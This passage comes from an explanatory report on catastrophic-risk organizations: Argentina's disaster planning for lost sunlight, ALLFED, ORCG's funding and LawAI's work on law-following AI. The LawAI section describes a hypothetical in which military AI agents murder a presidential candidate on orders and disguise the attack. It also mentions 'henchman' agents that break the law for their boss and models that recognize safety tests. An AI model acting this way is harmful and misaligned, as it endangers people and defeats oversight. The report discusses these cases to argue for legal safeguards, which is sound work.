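| | Flood | Supervolcano |
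|---|---|---|
| Chance in five years | 10% | 0.05% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths (chance × deaths) | 10 | 500 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Impact score | 3 | 5 |
| Likelihood score × impact score | 12 | 5 |

The eruption's expected deaths are 50 times the flood's, but the flood scores more than twice as high. The scale gives a million deaths the same score as 1,001. Adding higher impact bands would help, but officials would still have to estimate the likelihood of something that has never happened in their country.

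Argentina's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (2026) instead treats risk as a combination of the hazard, the people exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how well they can cope. It divides the country into five regions and rates each region's exposure to at least 17 dangers on a scale from "very high" to "nonexistent". The dangers include earthquakes, several kinds of flood, dam failures, heavy snow and pandemics. Commissions of scientists and officials then set goals for ten themes, most of them single hazards.

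Even familiar dangers can get too little attention under this system. An earthquake in 1944 destroyed San Juan and killed 10,000 people, the worst catastrophe in Argentina's history. According to the plan, the country has never taken earthquakes as seriously as it should because they usually miss the most populated areas. Droughts got their own commission only in 2022, during a drought that lasted three years. If Argentina creates commissions only for dangers that are already happening, those that nobody alive has experienced will go without one for a long time.

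Lost sunlight also doesn't fit neatly into a plan organized by hazard, because it could have several causes that would all do their harm through failed harvests. Argentina has 39 active volcanoes and is exposed to ash from more than 90 in Chile, so its plan has a detailed section on eruptions. The section lists ash that stays in the atmosphere as an indirect effect. But its goals are monitoring, warnings and emergency response, and it advises provinces to store masks, mattresses, water and food for people near a volcano. It does not cover an eruption on another continent that ruins Argentina's wheat crop.

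### Who wrote the Argentina proposal?

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (2023) was an attempt to fill this gap. The group, which works on Spanish-speaking countries, later became the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG). The EA Forum's *Argentina* page credits the post presenting the report to nine people, including Denkenberger and two of his ALLFED colleagues.

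The researchers chose Argentina by comparing Latin American countries on supply chain resilience, political stability, government effectiveness and ability to feed themselves in a nuclear winter. The comparison identified Argentina, Uruguay and Chile as priorities, and Argentina could produce the most food. It is in the temperate south and has extensive farmland, oil and gas.

To work out whom to talk to, they also counted 18 ministries with 110 offices in Argentina's disaster system and narrowed these to ten, including the agricultural emergency office and the military's emergency coordinators. Without this step, a foreign research group could easily write a good report and send it to the wrong ministry.

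The group held 11 interviews with experts and officials. Four of the five international experts came from ALLFED, which also helped build the model. The proposal therefore applies ALLFED's ideas to one country and gives little independent evidence that they would work.

### Crops, stocks and trade

In the 150 Tg case, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales expected Argentina's yields to fall by up to 73%. Without any response, more than a million Argentines could starve, beginning about two years after the disaster.

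Argentina normally produces more than ten times the calories its people need. Even in the severe winter, it would produce about four times their needs, but if most of the crops still went to animal feed and biofuel, the rest would barely be enough. The first priority would therefore be to redirect that grain to people, along with the rationing and waste reduction that ALLFED proposes for the whole world.

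The proposals for producing more food vary a good deal in how realistic they are:

- **Crops.** Farmers would move potatoes, wheat and cold-tolerant maize to warmer latitudes. They would increase the planted area from 37 million hectares to the 43 million that are easy to cultivate. A more ambitious version reaches 72 million hectares in three years by plowing up pasture.
- **Greenhouses.** Builders would expand simple greenhouses from 6,500 hectares to about 2.3 million in two years.
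- **Seaweed.** Argentina would revive an industry that once harvested more than 30,000 tonnes a year and has almost disappeared. The report recommends at least 10,000 hectares, but only for winters with less than 50 Tg of soot. The country lacks trained workers and rope.
- **Factories.** Paper and biofuel plants would switch to making sugar, and others would make microbial protein.

The greenhouse target is hard to believe, because it is nearly twice the area of all the world's greenhouses in 2019, by the figures Rivers and colleagues use. But Argentina would not need the greenhouses to feed itself. According to the model, the other measures would raise production to about five times the population's needs, and adding the greenhouses and extra land would raise it to about seven times.

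A journal version, *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, 2024), counts the food left after animal feed and industrial use. According to its abstract, Argentina would have 1,500 calories per person a day without adaptation, which would mean national famine. With adaptation it would have 7,800 to 14,000, or three to six times what Argentines need.

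Argentina's plan matters to other countries because of the surplus. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales calculated that exports could save almost 300 million people. Argentina would also have its own reasons to keep trading. In 2020 it used 5 million tonnes of fertilizer but produced only 2.3 million, and it would need imported plastic for greenhouses. The report suggests that the state buy harvests in advance at a guaranteed minimum price, so that farmers can afford to plant unfamiliar crops, while keeping food affordable for poor people.

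The report's trade proposals include importing nitrogen fertilizer from Brazil and the United States, but its 150 Tg soot scenario is a war between the United States and Russia. American factories might not be running, and American farmers would want whatever the factories did produce. The fertilizer would be easier to get after a volcanic eruption that left industry intact.

### What did the government do with it?

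The first response was encouraging. Silvia La Ruffa, who ran the executive secretariat of Argentina's disaster system, wrote the report's foreword in June 2023. She acknowledged that the national plan did not cover the loss of sunlight. She invited the group to join the official register of associations that work on disaster risk, and hoped its recommendations would be useful for the next plan, which was then due to cover 2024 to 2030.

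Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) joined the register and, in a mid-2023 update, said it would contribute a section on global catastrophic risk to the plan, which would be "the world's first" to have one. Later that year, ORCG reported a smaller success. A commission on information and risk scenarios had included ORCG's chapter on extreme food catastrophes in its work manual. Such a manual guides the people who draft a plan but does not commit a government to anything.

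Javier Milei became president that December and began shrinking the state. According to the plan, officials revised their draft to match the new government's restructuring, merging topics and changing which agencies were involved. La Ruffa had counted 19 technical commissions in 2023, and the final plan has ten. The commission that took ORCG's chapter seems to have merged with others on communication and education. The executive secretariat moved to a new Federal Emergency Agency.

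The new plan covers 2025 to 2029. Officials presented it to the National Council for disaster risk in August 2025, and the security minister approved it on April 14, 2026, according to the Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional's *Resolución 334/2026* (2026). El Cronista's headline, *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* ("Against floods, fires and droughts", 2026), describes the plan well. None of its 22 strategic and 75 specific objectives is about a global loss of sunlight or a worldwide food shortage.

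It is not clear why the chapter disappeared. Officials may have dropped it when they merged the commissions, or they may never have planned to move it from the manual to the plan. ORCG had already lowered its expectations before Milei took office, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

Getting the chapter into the plan might not have achieved much anyway. The law provided for two disaster funds, one for prevention and one for emergencies, and the government abolished the emergency fund in 2024. The plan's investment goal for 2029 is a financial structure that would allow Argentina to "evaluate the possibility" of investing in projects that reduce disaster risk. A paragraph about nuclear winter in the plan would not have paid for seed or rope, but it would have given some official a reason to think about the problem and ORCG something to hold the government to.

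A practice exercise might be more useful than a paragraph in a national plan. ORCG's *Don't let other global catastrophic risks fall behind* (2024) asked donors for $55,000 to $85,000 to run one with Argentine decision-makers. Officials would have had to decide, for instance, when to stop exporting beef or who should order farmers to slaughter their herds. They would remember the exercise better than a report, though they might leave when the government changed.

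The next formal opportunities are a progress report due in 2026 or 2027 and the new plan that officials should begin after their final review in 2029. The volcano commission might be the easiest route back into the planning process because its scientists already track ash, and large eruptions have dimmed the sun before. The Tambora eruption in Indonesia caused the "year without a summer" in 1816.

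### ALLFED's contacts with other governments

ALLFED set up a policy team in 2024, and it chooses countries for plans like Argentina's partly by modeling where it could have the most effect. According to its policy page, ALLFED wants governments to include food catastrophes in disaster planning, make cheap reforms, train their own experts and sign agreements with other countries before a disaster. It also expects that officials may be more willing to listen if another country has already acted. ALLFED cannot yet point to Argentina as the first example, so the outcome there was a setback for its work elsewhere.

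Most of the other engagements ALLFED described in its review of 2025 were about making contacts. It "deepened engagement" with the UN disaster risk office's Global Platform, where governments and others discuss disaster planning, and built relationships with new partners there. It reached Japanese policymakers through the University of Tokyo. It also lists Plant Health Australia, which coordinates work on crop pests and diseases, as a partner.

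In 2022, ALLFED wrote a proposal for food security in the United States after a loss of sunlight. It later started a US policy project with money from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. In late 2024, ORCG was looking for $40,000 to $60,000 to write a report on Brazil like the one on Argentina. A Portuguese-language paper on Latin American farming without sunlight had come out that year.

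None of these is a law, a government budget or a section of an official plan. The Longview money pays for persuading officials, not for preparing farms. Early contacts are necessary, and governments often take years to act on an idea, but a charity can always find new people to talk to without changing policy. ALLFED's *2025 - 2026 Organizational Strategy* includes plans to develop indicators of its impact and ask policymakers for feedback. Both would help outsiders tell whether a meeting led to anything.

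ALLFED now also describes the problem as "global catastrophic food system failure", meaning the loss of at least 5% of the world's calories or of people's access to them. This includes events much more likely than a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot. Climate modelers estimate that even a small nuclear war, with 5 Tg of soot, would cut calories by 7%, a larger drop than in any year since the UN's food agency began keeping records.

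The new definition should make the subject easier to fit into a national assessment. ALLFED's researchers have also used the UN agency's data to count how often countries lose large parts of their harvests, which gives officials some history to work from. But a government might prepare for a 5% loss, perhaps by storing more grain, and consider the problem solved. A reserve that covers a 5% shortage for a year would last about three weeks in an 85% shortage.

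### What it costs to run a regional group

ORCG began with a pilot program in Spain, where it wrote a report on public risk management and signed a cooperation agreement with Madrid's city government, according to an early post by Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. A new team started in early 2023. Within five months it had published two large reports and ten articles, and was drafting a report on detecting and containing infectious diseases in Guatemala.

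The group nearly closed the same year. In mid-2023, it was running on private donations and said it would have to pause its work by the end of September without more money. It needed $87,000 to operate from October to the following March.

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) later found funding for AI, but not for much else. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended two grants, $212,510 over two years for a website on AI risk scenarios (Open Philanthropy, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer*) and $110,000 for policy work in the European Union and Latin America (Open Philanthropy, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI policy work*). In an emergency appeal, ORCG warned that it might have to end all its projects on other risks, and tried to raise at least $55,000 within a month to find out whether any donors wanted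 to support them.

In late 2024, ORCG listed six projects that would probably not happen without donations. The amounts are presumably in US dollars:

| Project | Cost |
|---|---|
| Review of Mexican hospitals' procedures during COVID-19 | 25,000–40,000 |
| Paper on training needs for the Biological Weapons Convention | 35,000–60,000 |
| Report on pandemics and the North American trade agreement | 25,000–40,000 |
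| Report on food in Brazil after a loss of sunlight | 40,000–60,000 |
| Exercise for officials in Argentina | 55,000–85,000 |
| Handbook for governments on managing emerging risks | 100,000–150,000 |

All six together would cost between $280,000 and $435,000, about the same as the two AI grants, which totaled $322,510.

ORCG also worked on risks other than AI. By a rough count, five of the eleven publications in its review of the year were about AI (ORCG, 2024). The others covered pandemics, laboratory safety, food and risk in general. One project surveyed professionals in nine Latin American countries about biosafety and found that they most wanted training and stronger regulation. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, wrote the prologue to the group's report on Latin America and global catastrophic risks.

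The handbook is the most expensive item on the list, but it might help the most with rare disasters in general. It would explain step by step how a government can use the OECD's framework for emerging risks, which often have no record to consult. A ministry with such a procedure would not need a separate charity to argue for each risk.

### What can a local group do that a foreign one can't?

Language is the simplest advantage. In 2023 ORCG considered itself the only Spanish-speaking organization producing research on global catastrophic risks. Argentina's plan, the resolution approving it and the rules for contributing to it are all in Spanish. Translation software now makes the documents easy to read, but an official may still prefer to discuss catastrophic risks with someone who speaks the same language.

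Local groups may also find it easier to get access, but ORCG helped draft Argentina's plan without being entirely local. It had started in Spain, and its journal article gave an address in Baltimore. More than seventy government bodies, universities, companies and associations took part in the drafting, and ORCG gained access by joining a register for civil associations. Studying the system, speaking to the officials who ran it and arriving while they were preparing a new plan mattered more than being local.

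That access depended heavily on the people in office. The chapter might have had a better chance of surviving the change of government if one of Argentina's permanent scientific bodies, such as the weather service or the national farm research institute, had adopted the idea. The Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture lists the report in its online policy library, which keeps it available but doesn't make anyone responsible for it.

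The best argument for regional groups is that the same disaster would affect countries differently. In a nuclear winter, much of Europe and North America would be too cold to grow crops, while Argentina could become one of the world's few food exporters. An Argentine plan therefore has to cover export prices, fertilizer imports and refugees, while a Norwegian plan would mostly be about finding food.

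Another example is New Zealand, where Matthew Boyd and Nick Wilson run a project on how the country could survive a catastrophe. They have studied which islands would be the best refuges if a catastrophe blocked sunlight. The announcement of the Argentina report thanks them both and describes Boyd's paper as an essential basis for the work. Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand and Australia were well placed, but stressed that governments would have to plan how to ration fuel, energy, medical care and food. Researchers in Washington or London would have less reason to study how New Zealand would manage if its imports stopped.

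### Do the decisions that matter happen elsewhere?

Argentina has no say in whether the United States and Russia fight a nuclear war, and Latin American governments have little control over the companies building the most powerful AI. Someone who wants to prevent nuclear war or an AI catastrophe could reasonably fund a group in Washington instead of one that advises the Argentine government.

ORCG has argued that Latin America could still matter for governing AI. The region might attract companies that run large data centers, and it has a strong diplomatic tradition and many skilled programmers. Its countries could pass influential laws, and AI could cause large-scale harm there too. These are more possibilities than current sources of power. A company that disliked one country's data center rules could build in another country, unless several countries agreed on the same rules.

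The group's more direct route to influencing AI has been through Europe. It joined several working groups that helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help companies comply with EU law. That law applies to American companies when they sell in Europe, so small groups can affect those developers through the EU without going through the US government. ORCG was one of many participants, though, and there is no obvious way to tell what it changed.

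The objection is much weaker for resilience. Once a war has started or a volcano has erupted, the countries that could still grow food would have to decide how to use it. Argentina's government would choose whether to keep feeding grain to cattle, which crops to support, and whether to allow food exports while its own people feared going hungry. It would have little time to decide, since the report's model assumes that farmers begin moving crops almost immediately and that the worst harvests come two or three years later.

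## How did the Legal Priorities Project become an institute for AI law?

The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, began as the Legal Priorities Project, which looked for the most useful questions that legal scholars could study. It worked on pandemics, climate change, future generations and AI. It moved toward AI in 2022 and 2023 and had adopted its present name by February 2024.

### Which legal research does the most good?

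LawAI traces its roots to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. In its launch announcement of August 2020, the Legal Priorities Project dated the idea a year earlier, to the law school's effective altruism group in the fall of 2018. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. (The announcement lists the fourth founder as Jonas Schuett, apparently the same person as Freund.)

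The founders applied that approach to legal scholarship. In Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter said that legal scholars should choose research questions using first principles and evidence. A scholar might first ask whether rules for virus laboratories deserve more attention than rules for patents, and then study how to write good laboratory rules. The project planned to do both kinds of work.

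The Legal Priorities Project started with four areas: AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions. It considered adding nuclear security but thought it might be less neglected. In January 2021, Winter, Schuett, Martínez and their co-authors published a research agenda that replaced climate change with research on how to set priorities. They named space governance and animal law as areas for later.

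### The case for legal longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, Martínez and Winter define legal longtermism as the claim that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future. The case for it is that future people matter, law can affect them, and present law neglects them.

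Few people would reject the first premise outright. If a company buries poison that will leak in 2130, it does something wrong, even though its victims have not been born. The premise allows future people to count for less than living ones, but there could be a great many of them.

The second premise is harder to defend because legislators often change laws within a few decades. But a law can affect distant generations by preventing an irreversible disaster. If laboratory rules stopped a pandemic that would have ended humanity, the rules would have affected everyone born afterward, even if a later government repealed them.

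Future people's interests are easily neglected because they can't vote, sue or lobby. Martínez and Winter cite a count in which about a third of the constitutions in force mention future generations, usually when discussing the environment or natural resources. But in *'For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow'*, Bertram (2022) found that fairness between generations had spread through international and constitutional law for fifty years while staying mostly at the margins of legal practice.

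The premise that law neglects future people is weaker for climate change than for pandemics or AI. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* describes a sharp rise over five years in lawsuits that appeal to future generations, and in judgments that favor them.

One objection concerns standing, the right to bring a case to court. A person usually has to show harm to themselves, which someone born in 2150 cannot do today. A living person would have to speak for them, and two people claiming to do so might want opposite things. One might sue to keep a nuclear power station open to limit warming, and the other to close it to avoid leaving waste.

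Another objection is that courts lack the democratic authority to overturn an elected parliament's law on behalf of people who don't exist yet, because nobody can ask those people whether they agree. Martínez and Winter reply that living people support such protection, and they call legal longtermism "a democratic mandate". If they are right about public support, parliaments could pass the protections themselves, which would answer most of the objection. But public support in a survey doesn't authorize judges to act where a parliament has not.

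The last objection is that the future is uncertain. A reader of the Verfassungsblog article argued that well-meant laws could make the future worse, and that courts can't punish people for failing to protect it without clear criteria for what counts as a failure. Moral views also change, as they have on homosexuality and drugs, so a law that protects today's idea of a good future might burden the people it was written for. This objection is strong against detailed plans for the year 2300 but weaker against preventing extinction, because people need to be alive to pursue almost any values.

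### What legal academics said about future people

Martínez and Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities across the English-speaking world and, separately, more than 1,000 American adults. Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should.

In both surveys, people wanted the law to protect those living in the far future about two and a half to three times as much as they thought it does now. This gap was larger for them than for any other group, including animals, the environment and people in other countries. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers.

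Most of the academics (74.5%) also agreed that law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the future at least 100 years from now. For at least 1,000 years from now, 40.9% agreed, and fewer disagreed. The longtermist argument depends largely on the huge number of people who might live in the very distant future, so this is weak support for the second premise over the timescale that matters most to the argument.

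The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* reports that 68% of the academics surveyed saw a reasonable legal basis for giving standing to people living up to 100 years from now, and 51% saw one for people living later than that. 59% saw one for animals and 74% for the environment.

Participants could give a high score on a scale like this without giving anything up, because they didn't have to choose between protecting future people and lowering today's taxes or building more houses. They also wanted only about as much protection for the far future as they thought people alive today already have. Someone can want that without making future generations a top priority, so the result supports a milder view than longtermism.

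The article gives no response rate. If only a small share of the academics who received the survey answered it, those who did may have been unusually interested in future generations. The researchers also advocated the view they were testing, though that doesn't explain why respondents with different politics gave similar answers.

### Why the project chose AI

The Legal Priorities Project explained its change of direction in its 2022 annual report, published in May 2023. Researchers had come to expect transformative AI much sooner, which the project said it "did not anticipate 2.5 years ago". ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made legal scholars and policymakers take AI seriously. AI researchers were also starting to agree on useful measures, such as safety tests and controls on computing power, which lawyers could help turn into rules.

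The project also had reasons to expect less from its original program. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, policymakers and legal academics were less willing to listen to arguments about longtermism. FTX's founder had prominently supported the idea, and the exchange's Future Fund was the largest of the project's funders listed by EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* in mid-2022. The project also thought it had already made the general case for protecting future generations and would gain less from repeating it.

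It therefore planned to focus on existential risk, especially from AI. It would do more work on American law, because an American company was most likely to build transformative AI first. It would also write more short reports that officials could use quickly.

At that point, AI was the group's main subject but not its only one. LawAI now says it became convinced that AI was "the highest-priority legal challenge of our time" and decided to focus on it exclusively. A forum post on November 28, 2023 still linked to the Legal Priorities Project's website, but by February 7, 2024 the group was advertising a fellowship under the name LawAI.

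The mission changed along with the name. The Legal Priorities Project aimed to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish, while LawAI aims to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI". The new wording is easier to defend before a legislature, and someone could support it without having heard of longtermism.

### What happened to the other work?

The project's work on pandemics was still at an early stage. Laurens Prins, its head of legal strategies, interviewed biosecurity experts, drew up ten objectives that law might help achieve, and surveyed experts on which mattered most. The project described the resulting study as an internal report, so lawyers elsewhere could not easily build on it.

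On institutional design, the project held a writing competition about how governments could include catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis. It gave six papers prizes of $2,500 to $30,000 and published the top three. It later worried that timing and coordination problems had limited the competition's effect.

The 2022 report also develops the Most Important Case Hypothesis, that a law's overall value may depend mostly on what it does in a few extreme situations. For example, a privacy law might prevent $50 million of harm in an ordinary year but slow the response to a severe pandemic, adding $20 billion to the damage. If such a pandemic has a 1% chance each year, the expected cost is $200 million a year. The law would do more harm than good on average, though it would look like a success in 99 years out of 100. The project hoped to ask forecasters how particular laws would change the chance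 of particular disasters.

That approach would be useful for any catastrophe, and it is a pity that the group most interested in it now works only on AI. The project also wound down its research on general protection for future generations and said it would start no new major studies.

Some former staff took up related work elsewhere, often also on AI. Renan Araújo and José Jaime Villalobos, who both worked at the project, later sat on the expert panel on AGI that Jerome Glenn chaired for former presidents of the UN General Assembly.

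### AI agents that refuse to break the law

LawAI's best-known idea is law-following AI. O'Keefe began writing about it in 2022, and the main statement of it is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to do anything illegal for them.

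In one of their examples, set in 2032, an American president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents learn that the candidate will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus, so they hack the bus and steer it over the edge. They disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

A law-following agent would first work out that the order meant killing a civilian. It would then look for the relevant law and find that murder statutes and the laws of war both forbid it. It would refuse, even if it expected nobody to find out.

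O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when doing so helps its boss. They compare it to a drug smuggler who drives under the speed limit to avoid police attention. A henchman would refuse to commit crimes likely to get its boss into trouble, but commit others. Some customers would prefer a henchman, so the market alone won't get rid of them.

The example also shows why they think the case is strongest in government. The threat of punishment may not stop a president who expects immunity, and an AI agent does not fear prison. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey the order, and some would, but if software replaced them, a president would no longer need their cooperation. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them official power.

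But at present, the law places duties on people and organizations, not on software. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, admits that telling an AI to follow the law is currently a bit like telling a cow to follow it. The proposed solution is to make AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation and looks for existing parallels in Spanish law.

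More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants feared that giving duties to AI would draw attention away from the companies that build it. Others thought duties without rights would not work, because a fair trial of an AI agent might require a lawyer and a right to appeal. The organizers accepted that agents would probably need some such rights.

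AI models are getting better at interpreting the law. On law school exams, GPT-3.5's best grade in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's o3 got several A+ grades in 2025. Making sure that an agent will follow the law is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to pass a test before they are given sensitive government jobs, but models can learn to recognize tests.

### When the law is unclear

Suppose the president tells the agents that the target is a terrorist leader rather than a candidate. Whether the killing is legal may depend on disputed facts and questions that no court has settled. If an agent relies on its own reading of the law, it might reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyers share, and many copies of it would act on that conclusion at once.

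O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude the effects of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, which might let the agent's boss escape punishment but wouldn't make the act legal. American federal judges already do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would rule on an open question.

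This works badly for the government decisions that matter most, because many of them never reach a court. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. A president who wanted a rival dead could ask a loyal lawyer for a memo saying the killing was legal. An agent that accepted the memo would be little better than a henchman, but an agent that rejected it would be overruling an elected president on a point of law. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this conflict but leave it unresolved.

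If judges had the final word, a single district judge could change the behavior of every law-following agent in the country with one ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such cases first.

Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them only now and then, and people dislike perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore would not make AI agents obey every law perfectly, and care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules against injuring others.

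### When the law is unjust

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's own values mainly because law is more legitimate. In 2024, after Google tried to make Gemini's images more varied, Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Many people objected to a few developers putting their values into widely used software. Laws at least come from elected bodies, and courts can settle disputes about them.

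That argument depends on the government being reasonably democratic. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) asks what AI should do about laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. It also raises the less extreme case of an unchallenged tax law that harms most of the population.

Law-following AI offers a partial answer, because it forbids illegal acts but doesn't require an agent to do everything that is legal. If a government legalized the persecution of a minority, a developer could still give its agents an ethical rule against helping. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for such rules alongside the law.

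This doesn't help when the law forbids the right action. In the United States before the Civil War, it was a crime to help people escape from slavery, so an agent that strictly followed the law would have refused. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* discusses using international human rights law when a country's own law violates those rights. That would protect against the worst cases, but someone would have to decide which rights override which laws, and that decision would again depend on the developer's values.

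For these reasons, law-following AI seems more convincing as a minimum requirement for powerful AI agents in a democracy than as a general guide to how AI should behave. A dictatorship could use the same technology to create AI officials that would carry out any legal order, including cruel ones that human officials might quietly ignore.

### Treaties and chips

Treaty-following AI extends the idea to agreements between countries. A government's AI agents would refuse orders that broke a treaty the government had accepted. If two countries agreed not to attack each other's power grids, for example, each country's cyber agents would refuse to plan such an attack. Matthijs Maas, whom the Legal Priorities Project hired in 2022, has helped develop this approach.

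This could make promises between rivals more believable, but only if each side could check which agents the other was using. A country could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and use another for real operations. Countries also often disagree about what a treaty means, and many disputes have no court with authority to settle them.

Much depends on how military agents interpret the law. Commanders have no formula for deciding how much expected harm to civilians is excessive. An agent that was too permissive would kill civilians needlessly, while one that was too cautious might refuse to fire at a lawful target and get its own side's soldiers killed. In the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report, Denise Garcia called for legal rules in the design of military AI, which would require settling details like this.

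In 2024, O'Keefe proposed Chips for Peace, under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with other countries, and stop countries outside the group from undercutting these rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

The plan relies on the specialized chips that advanced AI needs in large numbers. These are easier to count and withhold than software because only a few companies can make them. In a related proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that would not run AI agents unless the agents were certified as obeying the law.

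Unlike the UN convention that the Millennium Project wants, Chips for Peace could start with a few friendly governments. But it gives countries outside the group, especially China, a strong reason to make their own chips. The offer to share benefits would have to be generous enough to make joining look better than competing, and members would have to keep their promise once they were ahead.

### Work on current legislation

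LawAI has separate teams for American and European law. Its European researchers concentrate on how the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, how regulators will enforce it, and the code of practice that goes with it. LawAI says this work has "significantly shaped regulatory implementation" in the EU, but gives no example of a rule that changed as a result.

The second draft of the code came close to the idea of law-following AI. It listed "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that could create systemic risk, and defined it partly as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the draft as a sign that policymakers are receptive to the idea, but don't claim to have inspired it.

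American bills have used similar language. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, both introduced in 2025, defined serious harm to include some conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a person did it. A Rhode Island bill would have made developers of certain models strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless, for some injuries caused by such conduct. Courts would then have to decide how to apply intent requirements to software. At the workshop, most participants favored inferring an AI's intent from whatever best explained its behavior, without trying to discover whether it had inner experience.

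LawAI describes its American team's work as rapid analysis and advice for policymakers, and says this work has been central to major debates. A typical subject is how a law should define a "frontier model", which O'Keefe, Winter and three colleagues addressed in a 2024 paper. A definition that is too narrow leaves dangerous models unregulated, while one that is too broad makes small companies comply with rules meant for the largest. The effects of such advice are hard to trace because legislators rarely say who persuaded them to change a bill's wording.

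### Was it right to specialize?

The decision to focus on AI looks good in hindsight. In their article, O'Keefe and colleagues called then-existing agents brittle and unreliable, and directed their proposal at future systems. Agents have improved quickly since then, and legislatures are writing rules for them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes legal alignment, the broader study of how AI should follow law, as an emerging field. A group that started in 2026 would have missed several debates where it could have been useful.

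The work is also in demand. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* recommends the group to donors because lawmakers need help writing AI rules that are precise and can survive a challenge in court. It adds that lawyers trained by LawAI have gone on to influential positions. LawAI says its former fellows now work in the US government, the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI institute and leading AI companies. Both organizations want donors to support LawAI, but the point about drafting is sensible, since a safety law offers no protection if a court strikes it down.

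The project was also too small to cover all its subjects well. In 2022 it had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers to cover AI, pandemics, climate change and institutions. It advertised four senior research positions that year and received 79 applications, but hired only one person, mainly because few experienced legal scholars knew the subject. Concentrating on one risk let the staff learn the technology and the legislation in detail.

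How much was lost depends on who else would do the work that the project gave up. Many other lawyers work on climate change, and the lawsuits on behalf of future generations have gone ahead without LawAI. Far fewer study the law of engineered pandemics or sudden food shortages. Some of the neglected questions are practical, such as what would require a ministry to plan for a global harvest failure, or when a government may seize grain or ban its export. Argentina's disaster plan left out the loss of sunlight, and no law seems to have required officials to explain why.

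LawAI could have kept one or two people on these questions, though this would have taken some resources from its work on AI. Its founders set out to find the legal problems that most needed attention, and one of their criteria was how neglected a problem was. By that criterion, the case for AI law was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because many more lawyers have since entered the field. The law of other catastrophes still has few specialists.

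## Who pays for these organizations, and how does money shape their choice of risks?

A single donor's gift established the Global Challenges Foundation, and another man's donations sustained ALLFED for years. The Millennium Project and the Existential Risk Observatory operate on much less money. Since 2022, the largest donors in this field have shifted their funding toward AI. As a result, ALLFED has shrunk to half its former size, and the Institute for Law & AI has grown. Few of these groups seem to have changed their subject to get money, however.

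### Three ways to pay for the work

Because Laszlo Szombatfalvy gave it 500 million kronor, the Global Challenges Foundation doesn't have to persuade a donor before it starts a project. If it invested the whole gift and spent 3% a year, it could spend 15 million kronor annually, probably indefinitely. It could also risk a large sum on one project. The $5 million it offered for the New Shape Prize was about 9% of the original gift, at roughly nine kronor to the dollar. The foundation describes the gift's purpose as spreading knowledge of the most pressing global risks and encouraging discussion of better and fairer ways to manage them, which commits it to a method but not to any particular risk.

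The Millennium Project says that the United Nations University, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for its feasibility study, before it formally existed. Since then it has taken money from the public, UN bodies, governments, foundations and companies.

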